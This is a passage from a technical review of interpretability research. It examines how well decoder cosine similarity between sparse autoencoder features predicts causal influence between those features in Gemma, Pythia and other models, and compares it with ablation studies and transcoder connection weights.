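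Laptev and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the permutation method, dropped its one-to-one requirement. They matched each feature to its nearest neighbour, even if several features shared the same one. To compare the two rules, they used each to convert feature activations after layer 14 into activations after layer 15, and measured how much of the variation in the layer 15 vectors the result explained. Nearest-neighbour matching did better than both the permutation and a weighted combination of the two nearest neighbours. The test covers only one pair of layers, and any method that copies persistent features well would do well on it, but the result supports the simpler nearest-neighbour rule.

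### Tracing a feature to its source

Laptev and colleagues give the fullest account of what cosine matching can do. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, Google's public SAEs for the model, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features. The public attention SAEs were trained on vectors in a different space from the residual stream, so the researchers trained their own on the attention layers' outputs.

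The method starts with a feature in the residual stream after some layer, with decoder direction f of length 1. It then looks for a source in the residual stream before the layer (R), the output of the layer's MLP (M) and the output of its attention (A). At each place P it computes

s(P) = max over k of (f · d_k)

where d_k is the decoder direction of feature k in that place's SAE. The feature with the highest cosine is the match, and s(P) is its cosine. Every feature gets a match this way, however poor. The nearest of 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.08.

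Laptev and colleagues read the three scores together:

| s(R) | s(M) and s(A) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | The feature existed before the layer, which carried it forward |
| High | At least one high | The MLP or attention processed an existing feature |
| Low | At least one high | The MLP or attention may have created the feature |
| Low | Both low | Cosine alone can't easily explain the feature |

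The line between high and low similarity differs from layer to layer, and drawing it takes considerable judgement. For example, a layer-7 feature for particle-physics measurements has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature about datasets and 0.30 with a feature about dark matter in the previous residual stream. Laptev and colleagues classify it as an existing feature that the MLP processed, but 0.30 is low enough that someone else could reasonably say the MLP created it.

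To follow a feature over many layers, they match neighbouring layers and join the matches into a "flow graph". This partly addresses Balcells and colleagues' concern that directions change with depth, because each comparison spans only one layer. But small changes can add up. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, so four such matches in a row can connect directions as much as 103 degrees apart. In the graph that contains the layer-7 feature, the topic changes from experiments and measurements in early layers to gauge theory and the Standard Model in later ones.

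### Whether matched features are active together

Laptev and colleagues first tested whether a feature's matches are active on the same tokens as the feature. They took 250 samples from each of four datasets (general web text, children's stories, mathematical text and Python code) and five random tokens from each sample. For every active feature at every layer, they recorded which of its three matches were also active. This sorted the features into eight groups, including one with no active match.

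The scores generally matched the groups. For example, features whose only active match was in the MLP tended to have a high s(M) and a low s(R). Laptev and colleagues tested the differences between each pair of groups for statistical significance, separately for each dataset and layer. Between features with only an active MLP match and features with active MLP and attention matches, s(A) differed significantly in every test, as the scheme predicts. But s(R) also differed significantly in 67% of the tests and s(M) in 72%, although the residual match was inactive in both groups and the MLP match was active in both. With so many observations, even very small differences can be significant, so significance doesn't measure how accurately a cosine score predicts which match is active.

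Features with no active match formed the largest group overall. Laptev and colleagues suggest sporadic activation or matching errors as possible reasons. The same feature could also fall into different groups on different tokens, which a fixed cosine can't capture. For instance, a feature with only an active attention match on one token had a 0.45 probability of appearing in the group with both residual and attention matches.

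In the last ten or so layers of Gemma 2 2B, a growing share of features had an active match only in the previous residual stream, which suggests that later layers mostly pass features along. Balcells and colleagues found the opposite trend in GPT-2 small, with the most turnover in later layers. The two models may differ, but the studies also used different criteria for a match. Balcells and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.95 over millions of tokens, while in the Gemma study the nearest match only had to be active on the token in question.

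### Removing the match

In the paper's most important experiment, Laptev and colleagues tested for downstream influence by removing a feature's earlier matches and checking whether the feature switched off. They sampled five random tokens from each of 35 web texts and took up to 25 active features per token at each of layers 6, 12 and 18, for a total of 13,106 features. They subtracted each match's contribution at that token only, reran the rest of the layer, and recorded how often the later feature fell to zero and by what proportion its activation changed.

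They compared four ways of choosing what to remove:

- **Top-1:** the nearest feature by decoder cosine
- **Top-5:** the five nearest features together
- **Random:** one feature drawn at random from the five nearest
- **Permutation:** the feature's partner under one-to-one matching.

Removing the nearest feature switched off the later one much more often than removing a random feature from the nearest five. For matches in the MLP and attention outputs, removing all five worked about as well as removing the nearest alone. Matches in the residual stream had the most influence. When a feature had active matches in more than one place, Laptev and colleagues usually had to remove all of them to switch it off. They report the success rates only in bar charts, so the ranking of the methods is more certain than any exact rate.

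The random method is in one way hard to beat, because it draws from the five nearest features and so picks the nearest one a fifth of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that rank among near neighbours carries causal information. But none of the four methods deliberately removed an active feature with a low cosine, so the experiment can't show how many causes lie outside the nearest five. A stronger control would remove a random active feature of similar strength, whatever its cosine. Each method also grouped the later features by its own matches before removing anything, so the bars for a given group don't compare exactly the same features.

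The success rate approximates the precision of the cosine rule. It is the share of cases in which removing an active match, the rule's predicted source, switched the later feature off. It can't measure recall, because Laptev and colleagues tested only the matched features and left out later features with no active match, the largest group in the earlier test. Droste and colleagues later used ablation to look for the influences that cosine similarity misses.

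Some of the success is unsurprising because the residual stream carries vectors forward from one layer to the next. Suppose a later feature has the same encoder and decoder direction, has an activation of 10, and switches off below a threshold of 2. Its nearest match before the layer has an activation of 9 and a cosine of 0.95 with it. Along the direct path alone, removing the match lowers the later feature's score by 9 × 0.95 = 8.55, to 1.45, and the feature switches off. The earlier feature does influence the later one here, but mostly because the layer carried the same vector forward.

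Matches in the MLP output have a different limitation. The layer adds this output directly to the residual stream, so removing a match from the output confirms that the MLP wrote the vector, but it doesn't identify the earlier features that caused the MLP to write it. When the MLP creates a feature, researchers would most want to know about those earlier features, but their decoder directions don't have to resemble the new feature's at all.

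When Laptev and colleagues removed a matched earlier feature, the later feature was in many cases as likely to stay active with no active match as to switch off. They think this indicates causal dependencies that their method misses, and suggest that other features, modules, layers or tokens may be responsible. The result rules out the idea that the nearest match is usually the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how many earlier features supplied the remaining activation.

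### Steering with matched features

Laptev and colleagues also used flow graphs for steering, which means changing a model's output by strengthening or weakening features as it generates text. In one experiment, they tried to suppress scientific concepts, and another language model scored each text for topic and coherence. Weakening matched features at every layer up to a chosen layer worked better than weakening them at a single layer, and it depended less on finding the right strength. In another experiment, they promoted four topics, such as religion and weddings, starting from features at layer 12. Steering at several layers usually made the topic more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

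These results suggest that matching is useful for choosing what to steer, but they are weak evidence that the matched features interact. Matched features have similar decoder directions, so adding them at several layers repeatedly pushes the residual stream in a similar direction. This could promote a topic even if none of the features influenced one another. Laptev and colleagues compared their method with steering the starting features and with steering one layer at a time. To separate the two explanations, they could also have added the starting feature's own direction at the same layers with the same total strength.

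Laptev and colleagues also use flow graphs to explain odd steering results. Other researchers had found that strongly promoting a layer-12 feature for London led Gemma to write about fashion and exhibitions. The feature's flow graph passes through fashion-related features in the first half of the model, and Laptev and colleagues conclude that the London feature inherited some of their meaning. The explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known. A better test would be to predict an unexpected side effect from a graph before steering.

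### Identical and duplicate features

Researchers also use decoder cosine to decide whether two features are the same. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starting points and calls a feature stable if every other SAE has a feature whose decoder cosine with it is at least 0.7. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses decoder cosine to compare SAEs of different sizes, partly because it takes less compute than comparing activations. The two measures agree closely at high values.

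*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* covers more than 600 SAEs and counts two features in the same SAE as redundant if their decoder cosine exceeds 0.7. Redundancy was most common among dominant features, those with the largest average share of the total activation. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. The paper also found that features with a higher decoder cosine tended to have more similar written descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.42, which makes decoder cosine a useful but imperfect guide to shared meaning.

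Two features can be identical or redundant without interacting. Two SAEs trained on the same layer describe the same activation vector in different ways, so a feature in one doesn't act on its counterpart in the other. Duplicate features within one SAE also belong to the same layer, so neither is downstream of the other. Their high cosine similarity means they would have similar effects on later layers. It doesn't show that one affects the other or that their effects combine in an unusual way.

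*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes two features that have similar decoder directions but are rarely active together, from an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. One feature is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder cosine is 0.74, but their encoder cosine is only 0.21. In a sample of text, one was active 316 times and the other 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. The researchers then added a vector of equal length along each decoder direction, at positions where neither feature was naturally active. Both additions made "aim" more likely as the next word, raising the model's raw score for it by an average of 0.56 and 0.61. Across the test prompts, the two directions' patterns of effects had a cosine of 0.94.

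The two features are close substitutes, as their decoder cosine suggests, but they rarely interact because they are rarely active on the same token. When either one is off, their reconstruction overlap and joint effect are both zero. In a broader analysis, an average of 21.5% of the feature pairs with closely aligned decoder directions were also active at largely separate positions.

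## Ablation studies of decoder similarity

Laptev and colleagues removed only features already selected by cosine similarity, so their results don't show what share of interactions cosine similarity finds. Droste and colleagues listed interactions for one layer of Pythia-160M without using cosine similarity, and most of them connect features whose decoder directions are not especially similar.

### Building a list without cosine

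Droste and colleagues trained three SAEs, each with 33,024 features, that keep the 100 highest-scoring features on every token. They then looked for triples made up of:

- a state feature s, from the residual stream after layer 7
- an update feature u, from the output of layer 8's MLP
- a target feature t, from the residual stream after layer 8.

The idea is that s and u together produce t. In the earlier example, s might be *bank*, t the institutions feature, and u whatever the MLP adds when the context is financial.

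Three dictionaries of this size allow about 36 trillion triples, so the researchers considered only features that occur together in text. They ran 20 million tokens through the model and stored the 64 most active features for each token. To find which targets the MLP affects, they encoded the residual stream after layer 8 twice, once unchanged and once with the MLP's whole output subtracted, and recorded the difference Δ_t for each target. On every token, they kept only the triples with the largest values of |z_s z_u Δ_t|. They also discarded triples whose features were rarely active or rarely active together. Of 199 million candidates, 262,735 remained.

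They ranked these with an interaction score:

(E[z_t | s, u] − E[z_t | s] − E[z_t | u] + E[z_t]) / SD(z_t)

Here E[z_t | s, u] is the target's average activation on tokens where s and u are both active, E[z_t | s] is its average on tokens where s is active, and SD(z_t) is the standard deviation of its activation. A high score means that t is more active when s and u are both active than expected from their separate associations with t.

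The score comes from observation alone, so they tested every triple by ablation on 4 million tokens. At each token where s and u were both active, they subtracted u's contribution from the MLP's output, added up the residual stream again and encoded the result. Writing z̃_t for the target's activation after the removal, the ablation score is

A_z = (E[z_t | s, u] − E[z̃_t | s, u]) / SD(z_t)

They called a triple strong if |A_z| was at least 2, meaning that the removal lowered or raised the target by at least two standard deviations on average. Of the triples tested, 38,125 (14.5%) were strong.

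### Precision and recall in Pythia-160M

Each triple has a cosine between s and t and another between u and t. Among the strong triples, 88.0% have both cosines below 0.7, and 62.1% have both below 0.4. A researcher who looked only for similar decoder directions would therefore miss most of the strong triples, even with a threshold as low as 0.4.

Of the 3,211 triples with an update-target cosine of at least 0.7, 2,254 meet the threshold for a strong effect. This precision of 70% is about 4.8 times the rate among all tested triples, but the recall is only 5.9%, so most strong triples have a cosine below 0.7.

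| Rule for predicting a strong triple | Strong triples found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update-target cosine at least 0.7 | 2,254 | 70.2% | 5.9% |
| Update-target cosine at least 0.5 | 3,876 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| Either cosine at least 0.7 | 4,575 | not reported | 12.0% |
| Either cosine at least 0.4 | 14,448 | not reported | 37.9% |

The algebra predicts this pattern for a high threshold. Recall is low in large part because few pairs are similar. Even if every triple with an update-target cosine of 0.7 or more were strong, recall would reach only 8.4%. Moderate cosines are also informative. Of the 2,644 triples with an update-target cosine between 0.5 and 0.7, 61% are strong, compared with 13% of those below 0.5.

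The 88.0% miss rate is in one respect too favorable to the cosine rule, because it counts 2,321 strong triples as predicted when only their state and target are similar. The ablation removed the update and left the state in place, so the similarity between state and target has no direct bearing on the effect. If the rule uses only the update-target cosine, it misses 94.1% of the strong triples.

### The Gemma comparison

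Droste and colleagues repeated the analysis on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a larger model, using public SAEs with about 16,000 features. Cosine predicted strong triples better there. Of 12,139 strong triples, 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7 and 18.9% had both below 0.4. The 30,000 triples with the highest update-target cosines included 68.2% of the strong ones, while the 30,000 with the highest state-target cosines included 13.8%. If both sets came from the 231,198 triples that survived filtering, a random 30,000 would include about 13.0%. Ranking by state-target cosine would then do about as well as chance, and ranking by update-target cosine would do about five times better.

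The Gemma figures are weaker evidence than the Pythia results because the ablations covered only the 30,000 triples with the highest interaction scores. The other 201,198 may also include strong triples, so the 68.2% recall for cosine applies only to the ablated group. The precision of the cosine list is also unknown, since it can include triples that nobody ablated. The two runs differ in model, depth, SAEs and selection, any of which could explain why cosine did better in Gemma. Recomputing the Pythia figures for only its top-ranked triples would at least separate the effect of selection from that of the other differences.

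### What removing the update measures

It would be easy to read the Pythia result as evidence that state and update features combine in complicated ways that pairwise angles can't capture. Droste and colleagues lean towards this reading and describe most strong transitions as interactions that depend on the state. The ablation doesn't establish this, because only the direct path connects an MLP's output to the residual stream right after it. Removing u lowers the target's pre-activation by exactly

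z_u (w_t · d_u)

which is the update's activation times its connection weight to the target. The SAE then selects the 100 highest scores.

Suppose the connection weight is 0.3, the update's activation is 5 and the target's score is 5. Removing the update lowers the target's score by 1.5, to 3.5. If the cutoff for the top 100 features on that token is 4, the target drops out and its activation falls from 5 to 0. The decoder cosine could well be 0.3 too, so a rule with a threshold of 0.4 would miss this interaction even though the target switches off completely. Yet the update's effect on the score is linear, and the only nonlinear step is the SAE's selection of the top 100 features.

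Cosine can therefore fail here simply because it ignores how active the update is and how close the target is to losing its place, and because it uses the target's decoder direction instead of its encoder direction. The low recall shows that decoder cosine is a poor substitute for the connection weight and the update's activation. Showing that the model itself combines s and u nonlinearly would require an experiment that also changes s.

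In this experiment, the state feature s only selects tokens. If the update feature u writes the target feature t wherever u is active, any state feature that is often active alongside them can produce a strong triple. The same update-target pair can then appear in many triples, each time with the same cosine. Because the percentages count triples rather than distinct pairs, a few common pairs could strongly affect the 88.0% figure. Removing u on tokens where s is absent, and comparing the effect on t with the effect where s is present, would test this. If the two effects were equal, s would be irrelevant to the result.

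The interaction score doesn't fill this gap. It resembles the four-run formula for a joint effect, but its averages come from naturally occurring text, and the average for s includes tokens where u is also active. Suppose s and u each add exactly 1 to the target, so their joint effect is zero. If both are rare and each is active on half of the other's tokens, the four averages are 2, 1.5, 1.5 and nearly 0. The score's numerator is then about −1, even though the target is just the sum of the two separate effects.

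### How large a strong effect is

Whether a change of two standard deviations is large depends on which tokens the standard deviation is computed over. The formula for A_z restricts the averages to tokens where s and u are active, but it doesn't restrict the standard deviation, which apparently covers all tokens, including the great majority on which the target is off. A feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens, always at a strength of 10, then has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A change of 0.63 would count as strong, although it is only 6% of the feature's activation. The threshold rises to 20% of the activation for a feature active on 1% of tokens, and to 60% for one active on 10%.

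The threshold excluded 85.5% of the triples, but rare targets pass it much more easily, and it includes small effects from updates that are poorly aligned with the target. A different standard, such as requiring the target to lose half its activation, would remove some of these small effects and might raise cosine's recall. It is hard to guess by how much without the distribution of effects.

Negative effects also complicate the count. An update that suppresses its target will often have a negative cosine with it. Removing the update raises the target, which can make the triple strong because the rule uses |A_z|. But a cosine of −0.8 counts as a miss because it is below 0.7. Taking the absolute value of the cosine would recover such cases, but it can mislead researchers who then strengthen the features. In the toy model of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, one feature's true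 match pointed the opposite way. Strengthening the match as if it pointed the same way as the feature pushed the output into a region that a ReLU sets to zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero.

The pruning also affects the results, although it didn't use cosine and so didn't directly favour similar or dissimilar directions. Ranking triples by |z_s z_u Δ_t| favours updates with large activations, for which even a small connection weight produces a large effect. It also excludes targets that the MLP as a whole barely changes. Droste and colleagues describe their list as selected for precision, not as a complete enumeration. The 70% precision and 5.9% recall thus apply to features that are active together at a layer where the MLP changes the target. Many pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7 may never be active on the same token, and removing one of those pairs would change nothing.

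### An ablation that crosses the MLP

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Droste and colleagues removed the state feature and measured the change in the update feature. This addresses how a layer computes more directly, because the MLP's neurons lie between the two features and the effect depends on what those neurons read and write. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, tested on 500,000 tokens, 3,765 (91.9%) had at least ten active tokens and an A_z of 2 or more. The median effect was 40.6 standard deviations.

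The high success rate applies to pairs from the top of the ranking, so it doesn't show how often a typical state feature affects a typical update. The median also supports the suspicion that the standard deviation was calculated over all tokens, not only those where the feature is active. A feature's activation can't fall below zero, so an average drop of 40.6 standard deviations requires an average activation at least that large. If the standard deviation covered only active tokens, the feature would need almost the same strength every time it was active. If it covers all tokens, a feature that is active on about 0.06% of them easily reaches this ratio.

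The paper reports no cosines for these pairs. The algebra gives little reason to expect a feature that the MLP reads to resemble the feature it writes in response, and the 3,765 pairs with a measured effect could test that expectation. Both decoder directions have 768 entries, so computing the cosines would take almost no time. Comparing these pairs with lower-ranked ones would then show whether cosine separates pairs with an effect from pairs without one.

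### One feature ablated in many contexts

A feature's influence varies with context even though its decoder direction is fixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the final effect varies, using a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis.

They used Gemma 2 2B and three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the residual stream after layer 12. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. In each context, they ran the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature, and recorded the change in the logits (the raw scores for every possible next token) as an effect vector. They scaled each vector to length 1, so only its direction counted, and averaged the cosines between vectors from different contexts. An average near 1 means that removing the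 feature changes the logits in nearly the same direction across contexts. They also looked for looser patterns, such as effects that lie along one line but point both ways, or effects that vary within a space of a few dimensions.

Hoang and colleagues compared two groups of features. "Value-like" features carry facts, and the researchers selected them with a task about which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features take part in operations whose result depends on the prompt. In one copying task, for example, the prompt contains a random sequence of words followed by another word, and the model must repeat that word when the sequence appears again.

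Hardly any feature had a single consistent effect. Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data across the three SAEs, 25 (about 0.2%) had effects that shared one direction. Effects with some low-dimensional structure were more common, at 14% to 36% depending on the SAE. Of the 239 pointer-like features, three had effects that shared one direction, three had effects in a low-dimensional space, and 74 had diffuse or unresolved effects. The remaining 159 fitted none of the available labels. Hoang and colleagues point out that a copying feature has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the output must change even if its function stays the same.

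A simple calculation shows why such variation limits any predictor that gives a feature one fixed direction. If n effect vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of C, the best possible fixed direction has an average cosine with them of

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n) C)

For 64 contexts and a C of 0.1, this is 0.34, which is the most any single direction can achieve, whether or not it comes from a decoder. The same difficulty arises for influence on a particular later feature, for example when *bank* appears in some sentences about cheques and others about rivers.

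The study doesn't measure how badly cosine similarity predicts interactions, because it reports no cosines between the decoder directions of different features. Its labels also have strict requirements, so a feature that fits no label may just have an untidy pattern. Most importantly, the logits combine the effects of everything after layer 12. A feature could have a steady effect on a layer 13 feature while later layers use the layer 13 feature differently from prompt to prompt. Hoang and colleagues raise a similar possibility and suggest repeating the analysis at successive layers.

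### Steadier effects within one task

A feature's average influence on other features can look more stable when all the prompts come from one task, at least at the last token. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training, such as a passage that gives a new answer to a familiar question. The researchers looked for features that make the model follow the passage. To map how these features affect one another, they strengthened one feature at a time and recorded which five features at each affected layer rose most on average. The results were much the same with 10 prompts as with 200.

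They also plotted decoder cosine alongside steering effect, which few other studies do. They started from a key feature at layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B and found the most similar feature at each of the other layers. They then strengthened each one separately and counted how many answers it corrected. Both the cosine and the steering effect tended to shrink with distance from layer 28, so the features with the most similar directions also tended to correct the most answers.

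Zhang and colleagues also added the layer-28 feature's own decoder vector to the residual stream at earlier layers, and this worked about as well as adding it at layer 28. They conclude that similar features are effective because they add nearly the same vector to the stream. Laptev and colleagues' steering experiments lacked this control. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that steering with matched features works in large part because the residual stream carries the vector forward, and doesn't require one feature to trigger another.

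Zhang and colleagues think that effective features at more distant layers, which have less similar directions, activate the key feature through the model's computation. If so, cosine similarity again reflects the influence that the residual stream carries but not the influence that comes from the layers' computation. However, the evidence is limited because it concerns a single key feature, and because strengthening a feature well beyond its usual activation can have effects that removing it doesn't.

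### Comparing the effects of two features

Researchers can also ablate two features separately and compare the results. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, call the outcome causal similarity. For features from SAEs at the same place in a model, it is the cosine between their effect vectors, computed over all inputs together. If the rest of the model is linear, with a constant Jacobian J, it splits into two factors:

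causal similarity = ρ × cos(J d_i, J d_k)

The factor ρ is the activation similarity, which is 1 when the two features' activations are proportional on every input and 0 when they are never active together. The other factor is the cosine between the two decoder directions after the model has transformed them.

Under the formula, decoder cosine can fail in two separate ways. One is that the two features are active on different tokens. Causal similarity can't exceed ρ in size, so two features that are never active on the same token have a causal similarity of zero, however close their directions. In Pythia-160M, the features for "the" and for possessives are almost never active on the same token, so removing one is rarely equivalent to removing the other.

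The transformation J can also change angles. Suppose it keeps the first coordinate of a vector and sets the second to zero. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, but both become (0.71, 0) and have the same effect. The directions (0.2, 0.98) and (−0.2, 0.98) have a cosine similarity of 0.92, but they become (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0), so their effects are opposite. Both effects are small, so the difference between them is also small in absolute terms, though it is large compared with the effects themselves. This is consistent with the earlier result that similar directions have nearly equal influence per unit of activation.

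Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity don't constrain each other. Even with perfect reconstruction, either can be 1 while the other is 0. Their experiments on language models cover only activation similarity, so they don't show how often trained features behave like these extreme cases.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports the effect of removing a probe, a direction fitted to separate true statements from false ones, from the residual stream at layer 20 of a language model. This changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe, out of 16,384, changed it on 6.8%. Removing 16 features that were aligned with the probe and also had a large gradient, meaning that small changes in them strongly affect the output, changed it on 12.1%. Removing random features changed it on 0.7%. Selecting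 features by alignment alone therefore had about ten times the effect of selecting them at random, and also using the gradient, which reflects how later layers respond, nearly doubled that effect. The experiment compares features with a probe, so it is only indirect evidence about pairs of features.

The most thorough comparison of decoder cosine with ablation effects used the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random starting points and matched their features one to one by decoder cosine. Li then removed a feature and its match separately and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed.

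Li called a match strong if both its decoder cosine and its encoder cosine were above 0.7. Only strong matches passed in any of the three settings, so high similarity was in practice necessary. It was not sufficient, because only 59% (304 of 512), 79% and 89% of strong matches passed. In the Pythia triples, by contrast, most strong effects occurred at low cosines. The results differ because one feature can influence another without resembling it, while two features can replace each other only if they add nearly the same vector on nearly the same tokens.

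A control shows how little the decoder direction determines by itself. Li copied each SAE and shuffled its encoder directions among the features while leaving the decoder directions alone. Every feature then had a match with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, and none of the 640 pairs passed. What two features add to a layer differs, relative to the first feature's contribution, by

1 + r² − 2 r c ρ

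where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity and r is the ratio of the two features' overall activation strengths. For equally strong features with a c of 0.9 and a ρ of 0.95, the error is 0.29, which is already above Li's limit of 0.25.

This error predicted the ablation outcomes better than directions did. A rule based on it was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule based on the decoder and encoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86. Li added the more accurate rule after seeing the first results, but it remained more accurate on new images and on a second sample of features. On the new images, ignoring the decoder cosine by setting c to 1 made the rule slightly more accurate in one setting and less accurate in the other two. So once activations are known, decoder cosine adds useful information in some layers but not all.

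Features whose contributions closely match at the layer can still affect the output differently. Li found one pair whose contributions differed by only 0.178 on this scale but whose effects on the output differed by 0.451, and the mismatch persisted on images not used to select the pair. The later layers had magnified a small difference between the two features.

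## Connection strengths computed from weights

An alternative to decoder cosine is the connection weight, w_j · d_i, which uses the later feature's encoder direction instead of its decoder direction. Between two SAEs, this weight omits what the MLPs between them compute. Researchers can include an MLP in the same kind of product by first replacing it with a sparse approximation.

### Transcoders

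Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use a feature for Polish surnames to illustrate the limits of testing a connection on a single input. An intervention on one sentence might show that this feature, on the input side of an MLP, helps to activate a feature on the output side. But it wouldn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the surname feature is sometimes active without the output feature. Derivatives through the MLP have the same limitation, because the slopes of its neurons' activation functions depend on the input.

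A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that takes an MLP's input x and returns TC(x), an approximation of the MLP's output. It has the same two equations as an SAE, with ReLU as σ. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_i, where the first term penalises differences from the MLP's output and the second, the sum of feature activations weighted by a constant λ, keeps most features at zero. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also introduced transcoders in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, and inserted them into a model together with SAEs. They point out that this makes the model's computation graph strictly linear with respect to the MLPs and the attention matrices W_V and W_O.

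Once a transcoder has replaced each MLP, the nonlinear steps of the MLPs all sit inside individual features. A feature in one transcoder adds z_i d_i to the residual stream, the stream carries that vector forward, and a feature in a later transcoder takes its dot product with w_j. The direct contribution of feature i to the pre-activation of feature j on the same token is therefore

z_i (w_j · d_i)

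A feature's contribution depends on the input only through its activation z_i. If z_i is 3 and the connection weight is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5 whatever the text is about.

Weights alone can also show which tokens activate a feature. Dunefsky and colleagues take the dot product of a feature's encoder direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these, they could guess that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames without reading any example texts.

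Decoder cosine has even less to do with influence between transcoder features than between SAE features. An SAE reads and reconstructs the same vector, so a feature's encoder and decoder directions are often roughly aligned. A transcoder feature reads the MLP's input and writes part of its output, and the two can be quite different. Two transcoder features in different layers can therefore have a decoder cosine of 0.9 even if the later one reads nothing that the earlier one writes.

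However, a transcoder only approximates the MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, interpretability and faithfulness to the original model. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. But a transcoder can match an MLP's outputs without computing them in the same way. The connection weights are therefore exact for the model in which transcoders replace the MLPs, but they describe the original model only as accurately as the transcoders imitate its MLPs.

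### What the connection weight omits

As with SAEs, a contribution to the pre-activation has no effect if the later feature stays below its threshold. The product also covers only the direct path from feature i to feature j. Feature i might instead activate a feature in a transcoder between the two layers, which then contributes to feature j. It might also affect a later token if an attention head carries information there. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention route separately and take the attention weights as given, so their analysis accounts for the information the head moves but not for why it attends to the earlier token.

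Normalisation also rescales the contribution on every token. To account for this, *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula proposed in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which inserts a Jacobian J between the two directions, giving z_i (d_i · J · w_j). J describes how a vector changes from the earlier layer to the later one on a given input, treating the attention patterns, normalisation scales and activation functions as constants. The formula includes attention and normalisation, but J must be recomputed for every input, so the result describes the connection only on that input.

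When Golimblevskaia and colleagues use raw connection weights to describe features, they assume that a connection is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others. For each earlier layer, they keep connections at least three standard deviations from the mean. Many strong connections matched those they found when tracing the model on relevant inputs, although this observation is qualitative. The cutoff still keeps a fair amount of noise. If a feature's connections to an earlier dictionary of 16,384 features were pure noise with a normal distribution, about 22 of them would lie at least three standard deviations above the mean. They therefore run the model on each candidate token and keep only the tokens that activate the feature. They also warn that weights alone can mislead for features that depend on context.

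### A test with known features

Knowing the true features makes it easier to measure how much a researcher loses by looking only at decoder directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* used a small synthetic model that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and reconstructed them. Each input feature was zero 95% of the time, and errors on some features counted more than on others. The trained model dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22.

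The study then trained SAEs with 128 features each on the model's 8-dimensional vectors. One SAE kept the 4 highest scores on each input, and a deliberately poor one kept 13. The study matched each of the 22 true features to the SAE feature whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine with it. It then presented inputs in which only that true feature was active, set the matching SAE feature to zero, and measured the drop in the target's output. The ablation specificity is the ratio of this drop to the average movement of all the other outputs. A ratio near 1 would mean that removing the matching feature changes the target's output about as much as it changes the others on average.

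The median specificity was 168.8 in the better SAE, where the matched features mostly had the effects their directions suggested, and exactly zero in the poor SAE. In 17 of the poor SAE's 22 pairs (77%), the matched feature wasn't active on any of 500 inputs that contained the true feature, so removing it had no effect. Removing the matched feature also had no effect in two of the better SAE's pairs (9%), both with an absolute cosine above 0.9999.

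The study's abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90, which overstates the evidence against cosine similarity. Only about 11% of the poor SAE's matches reached 0.90, and the study identifies only one of the 17 inert pairs as above it, at 0.92. The threshold would have excluded nearly all the others. The two inert pairs in the better SAE are stronger evidence, because no cosine threshold could have excluded them.

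Across both SAEs, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of ablation specificity was 0.657, so cosine accounts for about 43% of the variation. Some of the correlation may come from pooling a good SAE with a bad one, since the good SAE had both higher cosines and higher specificities. In a rerun that retrained everything with fixed computing settings and left out inert pairs, the correlation was 0.859 in the good SAE and 0.471 in the bad one.

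The retraining also changed the poor SAE a great deal. This time 18 of its 22 matches (82%) passed 0.90, up from 11%, and 3 of those 18 were inert. The study attributes the increase to training having reached different weights, but the increase is far larger than the variation it had reported between random starting points. The share of inert features in a poor SAE is therefore very uncertain. The better SAE again had 2 inert matches out of 22.

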